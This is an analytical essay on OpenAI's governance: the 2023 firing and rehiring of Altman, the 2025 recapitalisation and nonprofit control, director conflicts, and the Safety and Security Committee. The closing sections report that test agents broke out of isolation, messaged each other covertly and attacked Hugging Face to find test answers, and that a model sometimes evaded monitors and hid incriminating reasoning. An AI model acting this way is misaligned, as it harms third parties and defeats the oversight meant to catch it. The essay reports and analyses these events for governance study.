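On Sunday the two sides negotiated all day over who would join the board and whether a law firm would review Altman's conduct, but failed to agree. The board appointed Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive and, in a firmer statement, called the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Just before midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new laboratory and invited other OpenAI employees to join them.

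By Monday morning, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. The count later passed 750, or about 97% of the staff. Murati's name was first on the letter. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions.

Many of the employees who signed the letter also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a tender offer in which investors would buy employees' shares. A collapse that week would have put the sale at risk. It later went ahead at a valuation of about $80 billion. But Campbell testified that she signed because she thought Microsoft would care even less about AI safety than OpenAI, and that bringing Altman back was the best way to keep OpenAI's staff from ending up there.

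### The terms of Altman's return

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director, and accepted an independent review. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, partly because the departing directors wanted someone there who would remember what had happened. Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* confirmed that Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, would lead the new board, with Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, as the third member. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat.

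Altman testified that he had agreed to return only if the old board left and the new one was stable and "would work with me". Nadella and his colleagues discussed fourteen possible directors and vetoed at least two, although Nadella described Microsoft's contribution as suggestions. This looks much like the bargaining Hermalin and Weisbach describe. Altman had neglected the empty board seats earlier in the year, but in November he used the threat of leaving to help fill them.

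The old board won some concessions in the negotiation. Altman gave up his demand for an immediate board seat, and the directors refused to issue a statement clearing him of wrongdoing. These concessions lasted less than four months, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 after the review ended.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the review. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, they found that the dismissal resulted from a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that the board's statement about candour accurately described its reasons.

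The law firm WilmerHale criticised the directors for acting in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It concluded that they had "broad discretion" to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This only weakly vindicates Altman, since a board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to do so. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

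WilmerHale ruled out safety as a reason for the dismissal, although two of the accusations involved skipped or misreported safety reviews. These facts are consistent if the directors cared about the reviews mainly as evidence of whether they could believe Altman. Campbell did not think the model tested in India was very dangerous, and Murati saw her complaints as a management matter. The directors apparently did not think OpenAI was about to release something catastrophic, but they thought they might not hear about it if it ever were.

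OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's investigation, so outsiders can't see which accusations the lawyers investigated, which they believed, or how they decided that the conduct did not require removal. A full report may not exist. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, reports that WilmerHale gave Summers and Taylor only oral briefings, and that six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency. OpenAI says the committee gave the firm the resources and authority for a comprehensive review.

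### Why the directors dismissed him

Of the three explanations, the directors' lack of information fits the dismissal best. They objected above all to what they were not being told. McCauley testified that they lacked confidence that the information they received allowed them "to make decisions in an informed way". This explanation also accounts for the timing better than the other two. The directors had known about the ChatGPT launch for a year without acting, but they acted within weeks of getting a new source inside the company. The board's smaller size could also explain the delay, but the board had already shrunk by the time Sutskever approached Toner, and she testified that his and Murati's concerns materially advanced the directors' own.

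The mission probably raised the stakes. These directors were supposed to supervise a powerful technology for a charity, and McCauley expected the stakes for safety "to get a lot higher". But directors of an ordinary company might also dismiss a chief executive whose word they could not trust, and Mowshowitz thinks any responsible board would have done so on these facts. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company, so the financial risk they took is weak evidence of their commitment to the mission.

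The independent directors' conduct over the weekend is better evidence, because for about two days they accepted a serious risk to the company that they could by then see. By Saturday they knew that executives, customers and researchers might leave, but on Sunday night they still appointed Shear. That night Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want him in charge of artificial general intelligence. She was hardly neutral by then, but her description matches what they did.

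Commercial incentives are a poor explanation for the dismissal, since a board trying to protect the share sale would have kept Altman or at least called Microsoft first. Personal motives are more plausible. In October, Altman had promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level, and he was trying to remove Toner. Nadella suspected "jealousies", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. These grievances could explain why Sutskever and Toner wanted Altman gone. They explain D'Angelo's vote less well, since nobody has described him having a similar grievance.

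### Why they took him back

The reversal needs a different explanation. Between Friday and Tuesday, the directors learned that almost the entire staff might leave and that Microsoft would hire them. The incentive explanation predicts that a board will give way under this sort of threat. As far as is publicly known, the directors learned nothing in those days that made Altman look more honest.

The directors seem to have reversed Altman's dismissal mainly because they had little choice, rather than out of self-interest. Sutskever, who had shares, changed sides on Monday, while the three independents, who had none, held out until Tuesday. That order would fit a financial motive, but Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity. He said he feared the firing would destroy OpenAI and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day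 9* (2026). The independents also gave in, even though two of them lost their seats by doing so.

Nadella's offer also weakened the mission argument for holding out. Toner's remark that the destruction of OpenAI could serve its mission makes sense if the dangerous research would stop or slow down. Once Microsoft had offered to hire everyone, most of the same people could continue that research under Altman, with Microsoft's computers and no nonprofit board above them. The directors would have kept their legal authority over a company with almost no employees. By Tuesday even directors who cared only about safety had a good reason to settle, so their decision to do so does not prove that they had stopped caring about it.

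If the directors acted to protect the mission, the episode is more worrying, because their sincerity did not help them. Toner and McCauley later concluded in the Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Altman conceded on a 2024 podcast that the board had the legal power to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work". At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer had him clarify that the old board did fire him, then rehired him and appointed a new board. That is legally true, but the directors rehired him after the executives and staff had demanded their resignations.

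### Would giving reasons have changed the outcome?

Mowshowitz thinks the dismissal would have succeeded if the directors had explained themselves from the start. About 70 of OpenAI's 770 employees had not signed the letter by Monday morning. If the company could have survived losing half its staff, the board needed only roughly 315 of the 700 signatories, or 45%, to stay. Employees who had heard only that Altman was "not consistently candid" had little reason to take the board's side.

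Nadella mattered even more. On Friday he asked D'Angelo whether Altman had done anything nefarious, and D'Angelo said no and spoke in generalities. Nadella backed Altman once he was confident there had been no malfeasance, and he testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour. A specific account of the GPT-4 approvals might have made him hesitate. But he also testified that he wanted to protect Microsoft's investment and keep Altman and Brockman from joining or founding a rival, so he might still have made the offer even if he had believed every accusation.

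Murati was probably the person best placed to change the outcome. The directors had counted on her to calm the staff, and she knew much of the evidence against Altman because she had supplied it. Toner testified that Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow", without realising that "she was the wind". According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey, the directors did not tell Murati why they had fired Altman when they made her interim chief executive. They had explained their reasons by early Monday, when she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons". By then she had spent the weekend working for his return. She testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", so she may have thought supporting the board would destroy the company.

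The directors also turned down Altman's offer to apologise for misrepresenting some of them, which would have been an easy way to make one accusation public. They worried that people would take that incident for the whole case. The worry was reasonable, but the decision looks like a mistake, because one fact that Altman admitted would have persuaded more employees than a general accusation he denied.

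Publishing the whole memo would have been risky. Altman's supporters could have quickly phoned Lightcap about Y Combinator, and a single error might have discredited the stronger evidence. The directors would have done better to check the main claims before the vote. Kwon was the obvious person to ask about GPT-4 Turbo, and he was also among the executives who confronted them on Friday. If they had questioned him first, he would have known at that meeting that his account of the legal advice differed from Altman's. But every extra interview made it more likely that Altman would hear of the plan. Sutskever feared that, and Bloomberg News reports that employees who complained to the board were scared of what would happen if Altman found out.

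Sutskever himself now criticises his colleagues for rushing, for their inexperience and for accepting poor legal advice. On balance, better-checked evidence and a specific public explanation on Friday would have improved the board's chances considerably, mainly by making it harder for Murati and Nadella to side with Altman so quickly. It is much less certain that they would have been enough, because the share sale would still have been pending and Microsoft would still have wanted Altman.

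### Records that could settle the dispute

The DSB's approval log for the three GPT-4 features would show whether Altman misstated the panel's decisions, if compared with the minutes or emails in which he described them to the directors. Messages between Altman and Microsoft about India would show when he learned of the test. Kwon's correspondence with Altman about GPT-4 Turbo would show what was said about the disputed legal advice. WilmerHale's interview notes, or its full report if one exists, would show whether the lawyers checked these points and what Altman told them.

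Explaining the reversal requires different documents. The board's minutes from 18 to 21 November would show whether the directors gave in to save the company, to keep its researchers from joining Microsoft, or because their lawyers warned them of lawsuits. The terms of the tender offer would show whether investors could withdraw if Altman left. Microsoft's draft employment offers would show how credible the threat by 700 employees to move there was, since changing employers takes much longer than signing a letter.

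## Whether nonprofit control survived OpenAI's restructuring

The directors who took over after the 2023 crisis soon had to decide whether a nonprofit should keep controlling OpenAI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end that control, but it withdrew the plan in May 2025. In October it adopted a structure in which the nonprofit still appoints every director of the commercial company. The nonprofit chose its own directors for all nine seats, and those nine people also hold nine of the eleven seats on the nonprofit board that is supposed to control the company.

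### The founders' talks and Brockman's journal

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity that depended on donations. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* describes six weeks of talks in August and September 2017, in which Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever failed to agree on a structure that would let them build AI while keeping strong independent governance. They seem to have accepted that the best researchers would not work for a charity's wages.

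These talks later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit subsidiary in 2017, on condition that he control it, and left the board when the others refused. Musk's lead lawyer told the jury that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity".

In November 2017, Brockman wrote in his personal journal that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it planned to become a benefit corporation a few months later. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the entry in January 2026 when she allowed the case to go to trial. Brockman also wrote about how he might make $1 billion, and Local News Matters estimates that he has since made about $30 billion. He testified that the mission was his first priority.

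The journal shows that one founder was thinking about money and saw that OpenAI's public promise might not last. It is weaker evidence of a plan to mislead donors, because someone who writes that a claim would not be credible may be persuading himself not to make it.

### How the board gave up its plan to end nonprofit control

The commercial arm that OpenAI created in 2019 was a compromise. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, but the nonprofit kept control and was to receive any profit above the investors' caps. By late 2024 OpenAI wanted far more money and thought investors would insist on ordinary shares.

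The December 2024 plan therefore asked the board to exchange the nonprofit's control for shares. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little meaningful control over the business. The directors knew that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on 9 October 2024, when news of OpenAI's intentions first came out.

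Pressure on OpenAI grew in 2025. Musk and a group of investors tried to buy the nonprofit's assets for $97 billion. The bid failed, but it put a public price on what the directors were considering giving up. In April a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Early in May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta dated 15 May, still disputed the petition, saying it contained "serious misconceptions" about the organisation's charitable focus.

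Both sides attribute the reversal to the involvement of the Delaware and California attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company had made several changes because of its talks with the two offices and was better for them.

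The directors had the same mission in May as in December, OpenAI needed money just as badly, and as far as is publicly known, they had learned nothing new about the company. The main difference was that two officials with the power to sue had made their objections clear. This is fairly strong evidence that the charitable purpose restrained the board because someone outside could enforce it. A sincere director could still have supported the original plan, because after 2023 it was reasonable to doubt that a nonprofit could use its control and to think that a charity with tens of billions of dollars might do more good.

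OpenAI's need for money probably gave the regulators more leverage. Half of SoftBank's planned investment depended on OpenAI restructuring by the end of the year. A lawsuit by either state could easily have run past that deadline, so OpenAI might have lost $20 billion even if it had won in court.

### What the nonprofit gave up in October 2025

OpenAI's directors consulted independent financial advisers and approved the recapitalisation unanimously. Jennings hired her own adviser, the investment bank Moelis. The terms also had to satisfy Microsoft, which ended up with about 27% of the company, slightly more than the Foundation. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

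| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Controls the company | Loses oversight of the company | Appoints all the company's directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Profits above the caps | Shares | 26% of the shares, plus a warrant |

The nonprofit kept control of OpenAI but lost the caps on investors' profits. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, a journalist's critical account, says regulators let the company "kill its profit caps". The nonprofit's claim to profits above the caps would have been worth most if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, which its leaders think may happen. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in an August 2026 interview that he expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is correct,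 the directors gave up the nonprofit's most valuable right shortly before it might have mattered. In exchange, the nonprofit got shares that are worth a great deal even if he is wrong.

The warrant would give the nonprofit more shares, restoring part of what it lost, but only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. That would require growth of about 16.6% a year.

### The conditions in the two states' agreements

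The MOU bases the Foundation's control on a special class of shares, Class N. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and also has the power to remove them. In both California's text and Delaware's, "sole" applies only to appointments, and neither text specifies whether anyone else could remove a director.

OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors. If the Foundation reasonably needs the company's staff, research or models for its mission, the company must provide them free of charge. If the two boards disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

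The MOU adds further requirements to the rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety matters. The company must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's safety-related actions, and the California Attorney General must receive a copy. OpenAI has not published the contract. The SSC's chair cannot sit on the company's board, and at least one other Foundation director had to be off that board within a year of the recapitalisation.

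The remaining terms help California monitor OpenAI. Senior people from the company must be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new company mission or any material weakening of its Class N rights. Bonta can hire experts to review such a step at the Foundation's expense. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and the MOU ends only if both sides agree in writing.

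These protections are stronger than a promise on a website because a state can take OpenAI to court over them. But they have a large gap. The MOU leaves the decision to give up the Class N shares, "if ever", to the Foundation's own board, so the directors could vote to surrender control. California would get three weeks' warning but no veto, and Bonta or a successor would have to persuade a judge that the vote breached the directors' duty to the charity. A future attorney general could also agree to end the MOU.

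### Nine directors on both boards

When the recapitalisation closed, the OpenAI Foundation had eight directors, seven of whom also sat on OpenAI Group's board. In July 2026 the Foundation announced that David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the head of the financial company BNY, would join both boards. Christiano's appointment in September brought the Foundation's board to eleven, and nine of them, all but Christiano and Kolter, also sat on the Group's board.

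Whether Christiano's appointment meets California's condition depends on what "current" means. OpenAI and the California Attorney General agreed that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the SSC's chair would serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant someone already on the board when the parties signed, Christiano does not qualify. OpenAI's own summary of the structure fits this reading, since it described a second Foundation director who would "transition" to serving exclusively on the Foundation's board. That move would have reduced the number of people on both boards from seven to six, but the number has risen to nine. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy report published a year after the deal, accepts that the appointment met the condition, though "just barely", about six weeks before the deadline. Delaware asked only that two Foundation directors stay off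 the company's board, and two now do.

OpenAI says it made the boards overlap so that the mission and commercial success advance together, and "to avoid fragmented governance". A good argument for the overlap is that the directors in 2023 were badly informed about the company, whereas a Foundation director who also sits on the company's board gets the same information as its other members.

But the MOU already solves that problem in another way. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives everything its directors regularly get. If this access is enough to keep the person in charge of safety informed without a vote, it would presumably be enough for other Foundation directors too.

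The overlap probably matters less for safety decisions than for financial ones. On safety, the directors must apply the same test on either board. But the company's and the Foundation's interests can differ when the company seeks approval for new voting shares or the two negotiate over staff and services, and the same nine people represent both. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano need four of those nine to join them to overrule the company.

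When Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit, a lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. Taylor said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain thinks this ignores the oversight that OpenAI promised the two states. The question was about research, so the answer may be less revealing than it sounds, but "grantmaking organization" is still a strange description of a body that can dismiss the company's board.

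### Cerebras, Helion and Sierra

The trial also showed how much business OpenAI does with companies in which its directors have a stake. The table combines those disclosures, as *OpenAI Report Card* reports them, with a list compiled by Not For Private Gain.

| Director | Outside interest | Connection with OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Shares in the chip maker Cerebras; about $1.7 billion of the fusion company Helion Energy | $20 billion contract with Cerebras; talks about buying Helion's power |
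| Adam D'Angelo | Shares in Cerebras; runs Quora | The Cerebras contract; Quora's Poe service is a major customer |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which makes customer-service chatbots | Sierra builds on OpenAI's models and is an official partner |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm | The firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez and Robin Vince | Run Nubank and BNY | Both companies are customers |

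OpenAI signed the Cerebras contract about two months after the MOU. Brockman, who is not a director, also owns Cerebras shares. Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in total in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this a pattern of self-dealing. A US House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look at Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public.

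OpenAI describes its board more favourably and has listed every Foundation director except Altman as independent, including Taylor and D'Angelo. Under the MOU, OpenAI Group's board decides which directors are independent, so the directors judge one another's independence.

Companies normally handle such conflicts through recusal, in which a director with a stake in a contract leaves the room and does not vote. If Altman and D'Angelo took no part in approving the Cerebras contract, the charge of self-dealing is much weaker. The MOU requires OpenAI to have conflict-of-interest policies, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its policy, so outsiders cannot check what it required of the two men or whether they complied.

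Recusal works for a vote that is plainly about Cerebras, but it doesn't cover less direct conflicts, and disclosure wouldn't fix that. A director who owns shares in a chip supplier or invests in data centres also stands to lose if OpenAI trains fewer models, but nobody would expect that director to sit out a vote on delaying a release. The ties of Vélez and Vince seem much less worrying, since a bank that buys OpenAI's products has little to gain from a reckless launch and may well prefer a cautious supplier.

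### What a stake of about $190 billion does to the Foundation

OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion in October 2025. At the end of that year, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain estimates that, if investors received only new shares for that money, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3% of the company but rose in value to about $190 billion.

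Taylor thinks this wealth serves the mission. The more OpenAI succeeds, the more the Foundation can spend on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, and it has the money before AGI arrives. The shares could also make the Foundation more independent. It started 2025 with only about $14 million, and a poor charity that depends on its own subsidiary for lawyers and staff is badly placed to challenge that subsidiary.

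Nearly all the Foundation's money is in OpenAI, the company it is supposed to restrain. If delaying a model lowered OpenAI's share price by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $9.5 billion, more than nine times the $1 billion minimum it has planned to spend in a year. The MOU's rule on safety decisions excludes stockholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's. But the rule is much harder to apply to a charity's endowment than to an investor's profit, because a director could see the loss as $9.5 billion less for medical research, which is part of the mission, and feel entitled to weigh it.

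The warrant makes this worse. An ordinary share rises and falls in value with the company's performance, but the warrant pays nothing unless the share price rises more than tenfold, and then pays more the higher the price goes. Its holder therefore gains if a gamble on very fast growth succeeds and loses little more if it fails.

The Foundation could remove much of this conflict by selling ordinary shares and putting the proceeds into other investments. It would apparently still control the company, because its right to appoint directors comes from the Class N shares. Selling a large stake in an unlisted company is slow, but a public offering would make it easier.

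So far the Foundation has spent little. It made about $41 million in grants in 2025, up from the $7.6 million in OpenAI's 2024 tax filing. The planned $1 billion is about half a percent of the stake. The Foundation is not legally a private foundation, which would have to pay out 5% a year, or about $9.5 billion. *USD1 billion is not enough*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that everyone should agree the sum is far too small. New foundations need time to hire people who can spend money well, and this one made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. But at $1 billion a year, spending the $25 billion that Taylor announced as an initial commitment would take twenty-five years, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that the money matters because AGI is near.

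The way the Foundation now holds its endowment does more to make its directors worry about OpenAI's share price than to help them stand up to the company. This assessment would change if the Foundation sold a large amount of its stock and made grants faster.

### Where the word "safely" went

*OpenAI Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of quietly dropping safety from the nonprofit's mission during the restructuring. But Not For Private Gain, a critic of the company, rates OpenAI as having kept its promise not to change the mission.

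Accounts that disagree about whether OpenAI's mission still includes safety are probably based on different texts. The short mission statement no longer contains the word "safely" and now says only that AGI should benefit all of humanity. The MOU protects the purpose written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which is the text a court would read. In describing OpenAI's founding mission, the Delaware Department of Justice uses the phrase "including through the safe development and distribution" of AGI. The shorter statement may reflect what OpenAI's leaders wanted to stress, but there is no sign that it changed the directors' legal duties.

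### What the jury decided in Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI roughly $40 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, arguing that the company's leaders had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves unjustly, with Microsoft's help. He wanted the court to remove Altman, undo the recapitalisation and order that up to $134 billion be paid to the nonprofit.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jurors found only that he had missed a three-year deadline to sue. Musk said he had not understood how far OpenAI had moved from its mission until 2022. OpenAI replied that its for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft's first investment had been public knowledge since 2019. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez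 Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims.

So no court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed the charity. "The whole thing ended on a calendar," the lawyer James Rubinowitz told Local News Matters. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, welcomed the result and described the case as the work of a competitor who had not got his way. Musk said he would appeal, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) quotes him calling the ruling "a free license to loot charities". He may struggle to win, because appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a finding of fact and the judge said substantial evidence supported this one.

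The verdict also left open whether a donor can sue when an AI charity turns commercial. Bonta had declined to join Musk's case. For now, enforcement rests mainly with the two attorneys general.

### What would show that control is real

The best evidence that nonprofit control survived would be a decision in which the Foundation's interests clearly differed from those of other stockholders, and the Foundation won. Such a decision may come from OpenAI's reported proposal that AI companies give the US government 5% of their shares. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not said whose shares it would use. At the March valuation, 5% of OpenAI is worth about $43 billion. If all stockholders contributed in proportion, the Foundation would lose about $9.5 billion. If the shares came from the Foundation alone, it would lose $43 billion, more than a fifth of its stake, and the other investors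 would lose nothing. If the Foundation's board agreed to that, it would be hard to describe the board as being in control.

The public offering will be another test of the nonprofit's control. OpenAI filed for one confidentially in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026), and its finance chief has told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner. Underwriters and investors may want the Class N rights weakened or given an end date. If investors offer a higher price without those rights and the Foundation still keeps them intact, its directors will have given up money to keep control. That would reverse their position of December 2024, when they were prepared to give up control for money.

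OpenAI could provide some useful evidence with little effort. It could publish the contract that gives the SSC its approval right and say which directors recused themselves from the Cerebras decision. The Foundation could hire its own lawyers and appoint a chief executive, a post that was still vacant in September 2026. It could also move four of the nine overlapping directors off the company's board and make them observers there, like Kolter and Christiano. Six of the Foundation's eleven directors would then serve only the nonprofit, and the four observers would still hear everything the company's directors hear. Avoiding fragmented governance would not be a good enough reason for the board to reject this change.

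## Whether OpenAI's safety committee learns of dangers and acts on them

Since the restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation's clearest power over the company has been on safety, which it exercises through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee can act only on dangers it knows about, and it gets most of its information about them from the company it supervises. Two events in 2026 give some idea of how well this works. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company. In September, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did badly on safety tests.

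### From testing to release

OpenAI uses a policy it wrote, the Preparedness Framework, to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The framework covers dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research, and its highest rating is Critical. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, was the first model to receive that rating.

OpenAI's staff test a model first. For Astra, they combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). They concluded that, with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

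The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. It makes a recommendation to Sam Altman or his designee, who decides. The SSC can still halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, mentioned a "final review" in his May 2026 testimony, which suggests the committee reviews some models before release.

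OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, saying that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. In a test based on the July attack, Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of trials. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI mentioned neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the SSC in these two announcements, so outsiders cannot tell whether the SSC reviewed Astra or how it judged the monitoring result.

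If the SSC did review Astra, it had no written standard for a Critical model. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025 and left the safeguards for Critical models to a later version. OpenAI promised that version in August 2026, when it already suspected that Astra would reach the Critical level. The April 2025 text also predates the restructuring, so it does not mention the SSC's power to halt a release.

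OpenAI could change most of this process by itself. It published a separate, narrower Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, which penalizes breaches of that document. Not For Private Gain notes that the newer framework leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's duties and mostly covers models OpenAI has released to outsiders. The SSC's power is harder to remove because it rests on the memorandum of understanding (MOU) with California.

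### Who sits on the committee and what they can see

OpenAI's board created the safety committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Its first members included Altman (OpenAI, 2024), so the chief executive helped review safety decisions that he was responsible for making. According to Fortune (2024), Altman left the committee that September, Kolter became chair, and the committee gained the power to delay launches. The table lists the members under Kolter, including Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026.

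| Member | Background | Role on OpenAI Group's board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zico Kolter, chair | Heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University | Observer without a vote |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | Observer without a vote |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general who led US Cyber Command | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Director |

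If the committee decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano need the vote of at least one of the three company directors to stop a release. One of those directors, D'Angelo, also has a stake in Cerebras, which supplies OpenAI.

Kolter can attend the company's board meetings, which keeps him as informed as its directors, but they too rely on executives to tell them what is happening in the laboratories. With its own staff, the committee could question the safety teams directly. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has any, though OpenAI may have assigned people to it without announcing this. The MOU lets the Foundation call on the company's staff, so if the committee's part-time directors have no staff, they are missing an easy way to learn more.

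OpenAI has not published the SSC's minutes or a list of its decisions. In late 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever delayed or blocked a release, the news agency UNB reported. Outsiders learned of its two formal delays only because Kolter had to testify in Musk's lawsuit six months later. Ellen Aprill, the tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to disclose so little.

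Christiano's appointment improves the committee's ability to understand safety information more than its access to that information. Kolter already knew machine learning, and Nakasone knew cybersecurity. Christiano has spent years studying how models come to pursue goals their developers did not intend, and he has evaluated advanced models for the US government. He is better placed than most directors to notice that a reassuring test measured the wrong thing, but only if he receives the test.

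He also keeps his post at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under the recusals the OpenAI Foundation announced, he will not judge OpenAI's or its rivals' models for the government, which removes the most obvious conflict. It is less clear whether he may help write general standards that OpenAI will have to meet. The Foundation has not said who decides what counts as an OpenAI matter.

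### What OpenAI's staff knew before the July attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a very difficult cybersecurity test on several models. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to the test. They took credentials and private code, and also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

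The table shows what people knew at each stage. It is based on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and on Not For Private Gain's summary of the company's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | That team |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required" | The staff who responded |
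| 4–8 July | Agents crashed an internal service; security staff repaired it and testing resumed | Security leaders, who did not know the significance of what the team had seen in May |
| From 10 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network led staff to connect its agents with the attack | OpenAI's security team |
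| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part and said it was briefing the SSC | The SSC, at the latest |

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face. In its notice of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. California says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both accounts may be partly true, because OpenAI's alert concerned intruders in its own network, and Hugging Face had already announced the attack by then. In either case, Hugging Face knew first, and KQED reports that it had shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

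OpenAI has systems that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it did not run them on this test. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had already improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack.

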